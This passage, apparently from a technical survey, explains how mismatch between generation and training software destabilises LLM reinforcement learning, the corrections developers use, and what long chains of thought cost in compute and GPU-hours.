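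*Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. In a model without experts, the differences stayed close to zero, as expected from rounding alone. In a mixture-of-experts model, there was also a long tail of large differences, which grew as the two programs selected different experts in more layers.

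### Staleness, and when token-by-token updates are sound

Rollouts also become stale as the policy changes, whether a developer makes several updates from one batch or trains while generation continues. If training continues during generation, a long rollout may contain text from several versions of the model. Agent tasks make this worse because some take minutes and others take hours or days.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, put both problems into one formula. Let μ stand for probabilities from the generating software and π for those from the training software. For token *t*, with the text before it omitted from the notation,

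$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

The formula helps to explain why GRPO's token-by-token update works at all. The reward belongs to the whole response, so an exact correction would weight the response by the product of its token ratios. That product varies far too much to use. But if each token ratio is 1 + δₜ and the δₜ are small, then

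$$\prod_{t}(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_t\delta_t$$

and the right-hand side has the same gradient as an objective that handles the tokens separately. The approximation ignores products of two or more δₜ, so it holds only when both the mismatch and the staleness are small.

The longer the response, the closer each token's ratio must be to 1 for the approximation to hold. If every ratio in a 100-token response is 1.001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.100. In a 10,000-token response, the product is about 22,000 and the approximation gives 11. This is an extreme case, because real errors go in both directions and partly cancel, but long chains of thought still need closer agreement between the two programs.

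### Whether mismatch alone can cause a collapse

A growing mismatch might accompany a training collapse without causing it. To test this, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduces VeXact, a generating program that gives exactly the same probabilities as the training program. VeXact uses the same model code as the training program, and its kernels add numbers in a fixed order regardless of batch size.

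The first comparison of VeXact with vLLM used REINFORCE, a basic method that makes one update per batch and does no clipping. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vLLM run improved until about step 280, then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. A 1.7-billion-parameter model without mixture-of-experts layers was also much more stable with VeXact. Only the generating software differed, so the mismatch was enough to destabilize the vLLM runs.

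GRPO did not solve the problem, even with its clipping. Its importance ratio needs each token's probability under the old policy. The training software can recompute this probability, or the generating software can pass on the value it used when it drew the token. Both methods failed in tests with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. With recomputed probabilities, the training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered and finally dropped to almost zero. With the generating software's probabilities, it declined to about 0.4. With VeXact, it stayed at around 0.93.

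Recomputing the token probabilities with the training software leaves the mismatch out of the ratio, as if that software had generated the text. Using the original probabilities corrects this, but the gradient still comes from the training software's version of the model, and an improvement there may not carry over when the generating software runs the new weights. In the first ten steps of a small test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved opposite to the sign of their advantage, compared with none under VeXact.

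Developers may not notice the problem in time. When probabilities were recomputed, the usual measures of how far the policy had moved stayed close to VeXact's for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling.

### Capping the correction

Multiplying each token's contribution by its mismatch ratio, *k* = π_old/μ_old, removes the bias at each token but lets a few tokens dominate the update. Yu and colleagues calculated a bound on the expected error of the gradient for a trained mixture-of-experts model and found that the bound was more than 20 times as large with this exact correction as with no correction.

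Truncated importance sampling therefore uses min(*k*, *C*) as the weight. With a cap of *C* = 2, a token with a ratio of 100 gets a weight of 2 instead of 100. Masked importance sampling gives such a token a weight of zero. IcePop, one version of it, drops every token whose ratio falls outside a fixed interval.

These corrections can prevent training from collapsing. Zheng and colleagues deliberately made the mismatch large by generating responses in 8-bit precision and training Qwen3-30B-A3B in 16-bit, and they capped the correction at 5. With one update per batch, the basic policy gradient with this correction was the most stable method they tried and gave the best scores. Without the correction, training soon collapsed and entropy fell sharply. They also found that dividing each response's loss by its length, as the original GRPO does, lowered scores but didn't make training unstable.

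Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, tested several corrections for the mismatch on a 4-billion-parameter model that collapsed after about 300 steps without one. Only token-level truncation prevented the collapse. Most of the others delayed it but led to a worse failure than in the uncorrected run. In the VeXact experiments, the best results came from combining token-level truncation with rejection of whole responses that had a large accumulated mismatch. This combination came close to the run with no mismatch. Its thresholds are harder to find without such a run for comparison, and every rejected response wastes the computation that produced it.

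A fixed cap also treats similar errors differently. Yu and colleagues show that

$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where *p* is the training software's probability for the token and ε measures the disagreement in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A disagreement of ε = 1 gives a ratio of 1.02 if *p* is 0.99 and 2.55 if *p* is 0.1. A cap of 2 would affect only the second token, although the two programs disagree equally about both. Their method, calibrated importance sampling, instead uses a cap of 1 + λ(1 − *p*), which for λ = 1 is 1.01 for the first token and 1.9 for the second. It had the highest average over five mathematics benchmarks on each of three mixture-of-experts models, compared with the other corrections they tested.

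### Replaying the choice of experts

Developers can prevent much of the mismatch in mixture-of-experts models with rollout routing replay. The generating software records which experts handled each token, and the training software sends the token to the same ones. The training software still computes its own weights for combining the experts' outputs, so the router can keep learning.

Ma and colleagues found that replay halved the KL divergence between the programs, from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the value for the model without experts. Tokens with large discrepancies became about ten times rarer, and training slowed by only 3.45%. In one comparison, ordinary GRPO collapsed at step 120. They report that replay prevented such collapses and outperformed GSPO and truncated importance sampling.

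Zheng and colleagues got a less favourable result than Ma's team. With one update per batch, replay reduced the mismatch but did not improve performance. Replay makes the training software optimise a slightly different model, one that must use the recorded experts rather than those it would now choose. Zheng's team suggests that the results differ because Ma's runs lasted at most 180 steps and generated text in 16-bit precision, which is a milder test.

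The benefit of replay depended on staleness, which Zheng and colleagues varied by changing how many updates they made from one batch while keeping each update at 1,024 responses. They also tested an older form of replay, in which the training software reuses the experts it would have chosen itself under the old policy, rather than those the generating software chose.

| Updates per batch | What worked best |
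|---|---|
| 1 | truncated importance sampling without replay |
| 2 | clipping and replay of the training software's experts |
| 4 or 8 | clipping and replay of the generating software's experts |

With two or four updates per batch, leaving out either clipping or replay made training collapse early. With more than two, the older form of replay could not keep training stable. But all the stable runs reached similar peak scores, whether they made one update per batch or eight, so in these experiments staleness mainly made training less stable and did not lower the model's final performance. The experiments were unusually extensive, taking hundreds of thousands of GPU hours, but they covered only mathematics and rollouts of up to 32,768 tokens.

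### Matching the precision

Another approach is to make the arithmetic more exact. Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of numbers but rounds coarsely. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008. FP16 also has 16 bits but uses more of them for precision, so its next number after 1 is about 1.001. But it can't represent numbers above 65,504, and very small gradients may round to zero.

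Marek and Ryabinin cite a 2025 finding by Qi and colleagues that switching both programs from BF16 to FP16 greatly reduces the mismatch. Zhang and colleagues report that the switch did not prevent collapse in their tests. The two findings are compatible, because a smaller error can still build up over a longer run.

Microsoft AI uses bf16 for both generation and training, and found that this gave a much smaller mismatch and more stable training than the lower-precision alternatives it tried. This is evidence against 8-bit generation but not against FP16.

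Only kernels with a fixed order of operations, such as VeXact's, remove the numerical difference completely. They usually slow generation, because the software can no longer choose the fastest way to divide the work for each batch. They also don't reduce staleness.

### Score centering

Reinforcement learning is very sensitive to mismatch, even though ordinary fine-tuning works well on text from a completely different model. Marek and Ryabinin attribute this sensitivity to the source of the text, which in reinforcement learning changes along with the policy.

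Suppose every rollout earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. At some position, the training software gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, while the generating software gives them 0.6 and 0.4. When the first token is sampled, the update raises its score by 0.5, and when the second is sampled, the update lowers the first token's score by 0.5. The average change is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1, which moves the policy towards the generating software's probabilities. If the text came from a fixed source, this push would stop once the policy matched that source. But the developer copies the new weights back to the generating software. If its bias persists, it now gives the first token an even higher probability, and the next update pushes in the same direction again.

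In general, let *s* be the gradient of a token's log-probability and *s̄* its average over the tokens that the generating software might draw at that point. The expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[R\,s]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\,\bar s}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(R,s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

where *R* is the reward or advantage. Without a mismatch, *s̄* is zero and so is the drift. GRPO's subtraction of the group average shrinks the drift but does not remove it, because partway through a rollout the expected advantage is usually above or below zero.

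Score centering subtracts *s̄* from *s*. In the example, the pushes become +0.4 and −0.6, so their average is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. Unlike importance sampling, this doesn't use a ratio that can become extremely large. Calculating *s̄* exactly would require storing the generating software's probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position, which would take about 20 terabytes for 1,024 rollouts of 32,000 tokens each. Marek and Ryabinin keep only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and estimate the rest, which worked just as well in their tests and took at most 1% more time.

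They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics problems, using less and less precise arithmetic in the generating software. The less precise settings also compress the KV cache, the attention data that a model stores for earlier tokens. The table gives accuracy on the training problems.

| Generating software | No correction | Truncated importance sampling | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 58% | about the same | about the same |
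| 8-bit, with a 4-bit KV cache | collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers, with a 4-bit integer KV cache | below 5% | 12% | 30% |

Score centering clearly outperformed the other methods only in the last setting, which is harsher than most developers would choose. Marek and Ryabinin deliberately exaggerated the mismatch because they could not afford very long runs, and they used short rollouts. They argue that a mild mismatch does the same damage more slowly. This would explain why some researchers find 8-bit generation stable while Microsoft saw runs diverge despite its efforts to keep the mismatch small.

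Staleness, where the generating software uses outdated weights, needs a different treatment. In a test with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the generating software received new weights only every 64 steps. Score centering combined with truncated or masked importance sampling did best, ahead of score centering alone. PPO and DAPO didn't collapse in this test either, but they did when the mismatch came from coarse arithmetic. Their clipping limits how far a policy moves from the version that generated the data, but numerical errors don't behave like such movement.

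### A numerical fault or an optimisation problem

*Beyond Precision* argues that the mismatch depends partly on the training itself. A mismatch caused only by software should stay about the same size throughout a run, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiments it rose together with the noise in the gradient around the time training collapsed. Reducing the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch low with the same software and precision. They suggest that large, noisy updates push the weights into regions where rounding errors have bigger effects.

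Keeping the learning rate this low throughout would waste time early in the run, when training is still safe. The researchers therefore looked for a warning sign and found one in response length, which jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. They also proved an upper bound on the gradient error that grows with the square of the length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold.

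Their schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its original value. Each interval is about 1.8 times the number of steps before the jump. The first halving came at step 204 for a 4-billion-parameter model and at step 160 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Both runs then stayed stable and reached higher peak scores than runs with a constant rate. A schedule based on passes through the data would not have worked as well, because a run on a quarter of the problems collapsed only slightly later than a run on all of them.

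In the VeXact results, removing the mismatch kept training stable without any change to the learning rate, which makes it hard to call mismatch only an optimisation problem. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their learning-rate schedule with a run that had no mismatch, but their results fit Marek and Ryabinin's account. In that account, each update adds a little drift and copies it back into the generating software, and smaller updates add less. On this account, the numerical difference starts the problem and the learning rate determines how fast it grows, so removing the difference or lowering the learning rate can help. The schedule is easier to adopt, but it slows learning, and Zhang and colleagues tested it only on models without mixture-of-experts layers.

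### How MAI-Thinking-1 collapsed and recovered

As Microsoft AI raised the limit on rollout length while training MAI-Thinking-1, a model with about a trillion parameters, the model began to put foreign words into its English chains of thought. These chains coincided with sharp increases in the difference between the generating and training programs' log-probabilities, and training eventually became unstable.

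A stray foreign word is usually an unlikely token, and in Yu and colleagues' formula, the same disagreement changes the ratio much more for unlikely tokens. Microsoft responded with a reward for staying in English, which starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.0025 for each non-English word, reaching zero at 200.

Microsoft found that top-p sampling was about equally effective against single foreign words. At each position, the generating software keeps only the most likely tokens that together cover 97% of the probability, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. This creates a new mismatch. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.07, and the rest of the vocabulary shares the remaining 0.03. The generating software draws the first token with a probability of 0.90/0.97, or 0.928, while the training software still computes 0.90. The ratio of the training probability to the generating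 probability is 0.97, and over 100 such positions the product of the ratios falls to about 0.05.

In Microsoft's runs, the policy could diverge within a few steps if the training calculation included tokens that the generating software had excluded. The company now stores the list of tokens that the generating software kept and excludes the rest during training. It also reuses in training the experts chosen during generation.

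Before these improvements, restarting a collapsed run from an earlier checkpoint often failed because the checkpoint's weights were already damaged. Microsoft instead restarted by self-distillation. It fine-tuned a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning on rollouts generated earlier in the run, then continued training from there. The new model had learned to reason like the old one, without the damaged weights.

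This worked best under certain conditions:

- About a million rollouts were enough to match the old model. Many more narrowed the range of the new model's attempts and left it less room to explore.
- Rollouts from several late checkpoints worked better than rollouts from the last one alone, perhaps because they were more varied. Those from very early checkpoints lowered performance.
- A greater variety of problems helped more than extra rollouts of the same problem.
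- Including rollouts with wrong final answers worked about as well as using only correct ones. Microsoft eventually used only correct ones because it had plenty.

With self-distillation, the new model could lose the ability to handle long texts if the rollouts came from a stage with a lower length limit, so Microsoft mixed in some of its earlier training data. As the software improved, collapses forced fewer restarts, but the company kept using self-distillation to transfer its progress to newer base models.

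Microsoft limited the age of rollouts to 40 updates, which equals eight transfers of new weights to the generating software at one transfer every five updates. The company chose this fairly loose limit to keep more of its chips busy. A stricter limit would have removed more of the longest rollouts. Microsoft also cut the learning rate slightly for longer rollouts, from 10⁻⁶ to 9 × 10⁻⁷. Because it used all these measures together, the run does not show how much each one contributed.

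### What developers of the largest models use

*From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) examined 13 technical reports published between January 2025 and June 2026 on open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters. The table lists the fixes for mismatch first, then fixes that limit or reweight importance ratios more generally.

| Fix | Models whose reports state it |
|---|---|
| Masked importance sampling | Ring-1T (IcePop), Nemotron 3 Ultra, Ling and Ring 2.6 (a variant called KPop) |
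| Routing replay | DeepSeek-V3.2 (a variant called Keep Routing) |
| Truncated importance sampling | none (Ring-1T's developers tried it but did not keep it) |
| GSPO | LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 |
| CISPO | MiniMax-M1, MiniMax-M2 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | LongCat-Flash-Thinking (MiniMax-M1's developers tried it but did not keep it) |

No fix appears in more than three reports, and the reports on DeepSeek-R1, Llama-Nemotron, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss mention none of the fixes. Some of these models came out before most of the fixes existed, and the gpt-oss report gives no details of its training method, so the table shows only the minimum number of models that used each fix.

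Truncated importance sampling is much more common in public training software than in these reports. Six of the seven open-source training programs that Pan studied include it, and one turns it on automatically when vLLM generates the rollouts. Six offer masked importance sampling, and five offer rollout routing replay. In 48 public threads where users of these programs reported a training failure, the mismatch was the most common cause given. It was named in 12 threads, while 23 gave no cause.

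MAI-Thinking-1, which is not among Pan's 13 models, combines routing replay with matched bf16 precision. Score centering is newer than the reports in the survey. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) covers it alongside other new off-policy methods and lists Ripple-65B and the training service Tinker's StableReinforce as examples of industry adoption.

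## What long chains of thought cost to generate and train on

Generation takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning, even though generating a token takes only a third of the arithmetic needed to learn from it. Much of that computing power is wasted while chips wait for data from their own memory or for the longest rollout in a batch to finish.

### Counting the operations

When a model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A model with *N* active parameters therefore needs about 2*N* operations to generate a token. Learning from that token takes about 6*N*. The training software repeats the original calculation (the forward pass), then works back through the layers to find how the objective depends on each layer's inputs and on each weight. These last two calculations cost about 2*N* each. For *T* tokens, the standard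 estimate is

$$C\approx\underbrace{2NT}_{\text{generating}}+\underbrace{6NT}_{\text{training}}=8NT$$

With its 37 billion active parameters, R1-Zero needs about 74 billion operations to write a token and 222 billion to learn from it.

Any other model that processes the rollouts adds to the total compute. R1-Zero's drift penalty required a forward pass through the reference copy, which brings the total to 10*NT*. A PPO critic as large as the policy adds about 6*NT* because developers have to train it too.

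Training software also has to handle rollouts of very different lengths. If it padded seven rollouts of 4,000 tokens to match an eighth of 32,000, it would process 256,000 positions to learn from 60,000 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* describes avoiding most of this waste by sorting rollouts by length and packing short ones together into fixed-size chunks. Microsoft AI also packs rollouts, using up to 12,000 in a single update.

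### Attention grows with the square of the length

The 2*N* estimate leaves out attention, the part of the calculation in which the model compares each new token with the earlier ones. In the standard design, the token at position *t* costs about 4*Ldt* further operations, where *L* is the number of attention layers and *d* is the combined width of a layer's query heads, the units that make the comparisons. Over a whole rollout of *T* tokens, generation then costs about

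$$2NT+2LdT^2$$

and training costs about three times as much. Doubling the length of a chain doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

MAI-Thinking-1 limits the computation needed for attention by having only 13 of its 78 attention layers cover the whole text. The other 65 cover at most the last 512 tokens. The model's 34.7 billion active parameters account for about 69 billion operations per generated token. Based on the dimensions Microsoft AI gives, attention adds about 8% to this at the 8,000th token and doubles it at the 128,000th. If all 78 layers covered the whole text, attention at the 128,000th token would take almost six times as many operations as the parameters do.

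### Why generation uses chips poorly

A graphics chip can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory. Nvidia's H800, which DeepSeek used, can perform roughly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second but read only about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory. It can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

When a chip generates a single rollout, it has to read every active weight for each new token. Each weight takes up two bytes in a 16-bit format, and the chip performs two operations with it. That is one operation per byte, so the arithmetic units are busy about 0.3% of the time. Training doesn't have this problem, because it processes every position of a rollout at once and can use each weight on thousands of tokens per read.

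Generation programs extend many rollouts together so that each reading of the weights from memory serves more tokens. With 300 rollouts in progress, each weight is used for 300 tokens per reading, and the arithmetic takes about as long as the reading. A mixture of experts needs far more rollouts. MAI-Thinking-1 sends each token to 8 of the 512 experts in a layer, so each expert handles one token in 64 on average. To give each expert 300 tokens per reading, a copy of the model would have to generate 19,200 rollouts at once.

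The KV cache usually makes such a large batch impossible. Each attention layer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. In MAI-Thinking-1, the cache takes about 4 kilobytes per token per layer at 16 bits, or 53 kilobytes per token across the 13 layers that attend to the whole text. The table applies these figures to a group of chips with 100 gigabytes of memory left for the cache after storing the weights.

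| Length of each rollout so far | Attention operations for the next token | KV cache per rollout | Rollouts that fit in 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 5.6 billion | 0.56 GB | 177 |
| 32,000 tokens | 18 billion | 1.8 GB | 54 |
| 128,000 tokens | 70 billion | 7.0 GB | 14 |

As rollouts get longer, fewer fit in GPU memory at once, so each reading of the weights serves fewer tokens. The GPU also has to read a rollout's key-value cache for every token it generates, and batching doesn't reduce this because each rollout has its own cache. In MAI-Thinking-1, ten query heads share each cached entry, so the GPU does about ten operations per byte read, a thirtieth of what an H800 could do in the time that read takes.

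Microsoft AI calls cache memory the main bottleneck for problems that its model answers in one long response. If all the model's attention layers covered the whole text, a single rollout of 128,000 tokens would need 41 gigabytes of cache, and only two would fit in memory. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes another way to reduce the cache. In each layer, DeepSeek-V3 stores one compressed vector per token, plus a small part that encodes position, and reconstructs the keys and values for all heads from the compressed vector.

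Agent tasks can also require a lot of rereading. The model writes a short command, a tool returns some text, and the model has to read everything so far before it writes the next command. Suppose a task takes 80 turns that each add 1,000 tokens. Without a cache, the model would read 3.24 million tokens to produce a rollout of 80,000. Keeping the cache from earlier turns avoids 97.5% of that reading. Microsoft AI reports that 97% to 98% of cache lookups succeed in its main runs. Even with caching, the chips may be idle while the tools run.

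For finer feedback, scoring finished text with a process reward model or a teacher can take far less time than sampling continuations, even if both use a similar number of operations. The scoring model can process all the tokens in parallel, while continuations have to be generated one token at a time.

### What R1-Zero cost

R1-Zero is a useful test of these estimates because DeepSeek published the number of rollouts and chips and the length of the run. If its 5.3 million rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, the policy generated about 53 billion tokens, and 8*NT* is about 1.6 × 10²² operations.

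The run used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). The table compares this with the pre-training of V3-Base, which also used H800s.

| | R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | V3-Base, pre-training | R1-Zero as a share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 53 billion (assumed) | 14.8 trillion | 0.36% |
| Operations | 1.6 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.5% |
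| GPU-hours | 101,000 | 2,664,000 | 3.8% |
| Operations per chip per second | 43 trillion | 343 trillion | 13% |

The average length of R1-Zero's rollouts is the least certain figure in this estimate. *DeepSeek-R1* shows it only as a curve, which jumps when the length cap doubles. DeepSeek later collected training examples from a checkpoint of R1, which averaged about 6,100 tokens in mathematics and 7,400 in programming. It kept only correct, readable responses, and these are probably shorter than the ones it discarded. If R1-Zero's rollouts averaged 5,000 tokens, its share of operations would be half as large.

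A different average rollout length could not close the gap between the second and third rows. The average rollout would need about 79,000 tokens, more than the cap allowed, for 8*NT* to reach 3.8% of pre-training's operations. Including the reference model's forward pass raises the share only to 0.6%. Attention raises it further because it takes more compute on long rollouts, but the typical rollout was far below the cap.

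Each GPU-hour of reinforcement learning did about an eighth as much of the counted arithmetic as a GPU-hour of pre-training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts pre-training at 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. At that rate, training on R1-Zero's 53 billion tokens would have taken about 9,600 GPU-hours, and generating them would have taken another 3,200 if generation were equally efficient. The remaining 88,000 or so GPU-hours were spent on inefficient generation, waiting, grading and other overheads.

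DeepSeek gives no breakdown of these hours, but it describes steps that could take time. Its software worked in phases, and after most of them it moved the models out of the chips' memory to make room for the next. Running programs to test them was slow, so the software did this while the chips were busy with other work. V3's pre-training also used 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster than 16-bit, and this may explain part of the gap.

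Pre-training doesn't reach a chip's full speed either. When Microsoft AI pre-trained the base model for MAI-Thinking-1, its chips ran at about 20% of their theoretical maximum speed, partly because they had to pass data to each other.

R1-Zero was cheap to train. *DeepSeek-R1* estimates that the run cost $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Training R1 took another 41,000 GPU-hours, or $82,000, and creating the data for its supervised stages cost $10,000. The total was $294,000, compared with $5.6 million for V3. Neither figure includes earlier experiments, including trials with a 30-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek ran on older chips before it committed to the large one.

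### The long tail

Rollouts in the same batch can differ in length by a factor of ten or more. Most finish early, but a few approach the length limit. If training waits for the whole batch, the chips that generated the shorter rollouts sit idle until the longest ones finish.

Suppose a chip is generating 16 rollouts at once. Twelve end after 5,000 tokens, three after 20,000 and one after 65,000. Each step adds one token to every unfinished rollout, and most of that time is spent reading the model's weights, so a step takes about as long with one rollout left as with 16.

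| Tokens written so far | Unfinished rollouts | Share of the total time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5,000 | 16 | 8% |
| 5,000 to 20,000 | 4 | 23% |
| 20,000 to 65,000 | 1 | 69% |

The chip spends more than two thirds of its time on a single rollout. It generates 185,000 tokens in total, while 16 full-length rollouts would have produced 1,040,000 in the same time. If the longest rollout had stopped at 20,000 tokens, the batch would have finished in less than a third of the time and generated only 45,000 fewer tokens.

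A large batch will almost certainly contain a very long rollout. If 1% of rollouts reach the length cap, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of containing one, and a batch of 512 has a 99.4% chance. More chips don't help much, because the tokens in a rollout must be generated one after another.

R1-Zero's training schedule shows how tight this limit can be. Each batch had 8,192 rollouts, only 16 for each of the run's 512 chips. With 16 training steps per batch, the run's 10,400 steps took 650 batches over 198 hours. That is an average of 18 minutes per batch, including grading and training. To finish a 32,768-token rollout in 18 minutes, the model must write at least 30 tokens per second. At that speed, a rollout at the later cap of 65,536 tokens would take 36 minutes. Partly to finish the longest rollouts sooner, DeepSeek used speculative decoding, in which software predicts several tokens ahead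 and the model checks them together.

Response lengths also change during training. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues point out in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) that a division of chips and work that suits the start of a run can become inefficient later. A policy whose average response grows from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens needs at least ten times as much generation per update, even with the same number of rollouts.

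The longest rollouts usually come from the hardest problems, so cutting them short would remove some of the attempts the policy could learn most from.

Breakdowns also add to the waiting. Microsoft AI found that when thousands of chips were generating text, individual copies of the model regularly crashed, froze or slowed down. Its software restarts faulty copies, sends their requests elsewhere, and limits how much work a slow copy can accumulate, since one backlog could hold up the rest.

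### How much of each step goes to generation

When the phases run one after another, the time for a training step is

$$T_{\text{step}}=T_{\text{generation}}+T_{\text{grading}}+T_{\text{update}}+T_{\text{transfer}}$$

where the last term is the time needed to copy the new weights to the generating software. Gholipour and colleagues collect earlier measurements in which generation took about 70%, 85% and more than 90% of this time. The highest share came from tasks with long outputs. In their own tests, which covered the first 60 steps of training on requests modelled on a production service, generation took 49% of the time, and 58% in a version with longer chains of thought. Their responses were shorter than those in the earlier studies, which probably explains the lower shares.

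Generation accounts for 2*N* of the 8*N* operations per token, so by operation count it should take 25% of the time. The difference between that and its actual share, *f*, gives a rough estimate of how slowly it runs. If training takes up the rest of the step and the policy trains on every token it generates, the training phase does arithmetic 3*f*/(1 − *f*) times as fast as the generation phase.

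| Share of step time spent on generation | Speed of arithmetic in training relative to generation |
|---|---|
| 49% | 3 times |
| 58% | 4 times |
| 70% | 7 times |
| 85% | 17 times |
| 90% | 27 times |

These shares depend on the size of the model, the number of rollouts per problem and the resources needed for grading, as well as the length of the output, so a share measured in one setup is a poor guide to another.

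MAI-Thinking-1 fits the same pattern, although its phases overlap and no single step can be timed. In the largest job, 84% of the chips generated rollouts. If training had used every generated token, each training chip would have done about 16 times as much of the counted arithmetic as each generating chip.

The true ratio is lower because Microsoft AI discards many rollouts when it filters problems by success rate. A problem that passes the first test but fails the second uses 144 rollouts and contributes nothing to the update. If half of the generated tokens went unused, the ratio would be 8 instead of 16.

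### From a small addition to the larger expense

R1 used much less compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, but within two years some models used more for reinforcement learning. Lambert compares GPU-hours for three models, using their developers' published figures and, for the last model, some of his own estimates.

| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning GPU-hours | Ratio |
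|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 37 billion | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | 0.05 |
| Beam, October 2026 | 23 billion | under 4.1 million | 7.1 million | more than 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | 17 billion | about 0.11 million (estimated) | 0.44 million | about 4 (estimated) |

The American company Reflection AI released the weights of Beam, which has 501 billion total parameters, on October 16, 2026, as Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. Pre-training took less than four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. Reinforcement learning then took four weeks on about 10,500 GB300s and produced more than 100 million rollouts, about 19 times as many as R1-Zero's run did.

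At that size, Beam's run used as many GPU-hours in less than ten hours as R1-Zero's did in total. MAI-Thinking-1's largest job, with 4,864 GB300s, would have taken less than a day to use that many. Comparing GPU-hours understates the growth in compute, because a GB300 is considerably faster than an H800.

The ratio for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small is less certain because the company published how long pre-training lasted but not how many chips it used. Lambert assumed about 1,500. The ratio is also high because pre-training was very short, at less than three days. Reinforcement learning took nine days on 2,048 chips.

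Lambert notes that GPU-hours overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic because the chips spend so much of the time generating text. If the efficiency gap between reinforcement learning and pre-training was eightfold for Beam, as it was for R1-Zero, Beam's reinforcement learning would have used only about a fifth as many operations as its pre-training. The real figure may well be higher, since generation software has improved since R1. Hours still matter more than operations to a developer paying for the chips.

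Lambert also shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined computing power. Pre-training's share falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for reinforcement learning and other post-training rises from 5% to 55%. The estimate comes from outside the two companies, and the figures for later quarters are projections, but the trend agrees with what smaller developers have published.

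At the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, Beam's reinforcement learning would have cost about $14 million, 70 times as much as R1-Zero's. The true figure may be higher, because a GB300 probably costs more to rent than an H800. Reflection has been paying $150 million a month since July 2026 for access to GB300s and other hardware in a SpaceX data centre, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). That contract is for general use and runs through 2029, so the payments don't show what it cost to train one model.

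Long chains of thought also cost money each time someone uses the finished model, which gives developers a reason to spend more on training. Marshall reports that Reflection trained Beam to finish tasks in fewer tokens than other models of its size, and that Reflection is betting customers will care more about the cost per task than the price per token.

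## Methods that cut the cost and what each gives up

Because generation takes most of the computing power, developers try to keep the generating chips busy, generate each token faster, avoid useless rollouts and shorten chains of thought. Nearly all of these methods change the data the policy learns from. The main exception is speculative decoding, which speeds up sampling without changing the policy's token probabilities.

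### Training while generation continues

An asynchronous system runs generation and training on separate chips. The generating chips put finished rollouts in a queue and the training software takes them out, so neither side waits for a whole batch. If a batch takes 60 minutes to generate and 30 to train on, a step takes 90 minutes when the phases alternate and 60 when they overlap, which is 1.5 times as fast. Overlap alone can at most double the speed, but the queue also stops one very long rollout from holding up the others.

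The survey by Gholipour and colleagues lists some of the reported gains. AReaL, an asynchronous system tested on models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, raised throughput by a factor of 2.77. LlamaRL made steps 10.7 times as fast for a model with 405 billion parameters. These figures depend heavily on the baseline. StreamRL was up to 2.12 times as fast as a popular open-source program, but at most 1.41 times as fast as a baseline its developers built.

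Developers also have to decide what to do with unfinished rollouts when new weights arrive. PipelineRL loads the new weights mid-rollout, so an older policy generates the beginning and a newer one generates the rest. This keeps the later tokens closer to on-policy, but the KV cache for the earlier text still comes from the old weights unless the software recomputes it.

These methods introduce staleness, which can destabilise training. LlamaRL allows a delay of one step, while VCPO reportedly trains stably at a delay of 128 steps with an adjusted learning rate. Gholipour and colleagues found no study that compares two methods at the same delay, so it is unclear how much staleness a given task can tolerate.

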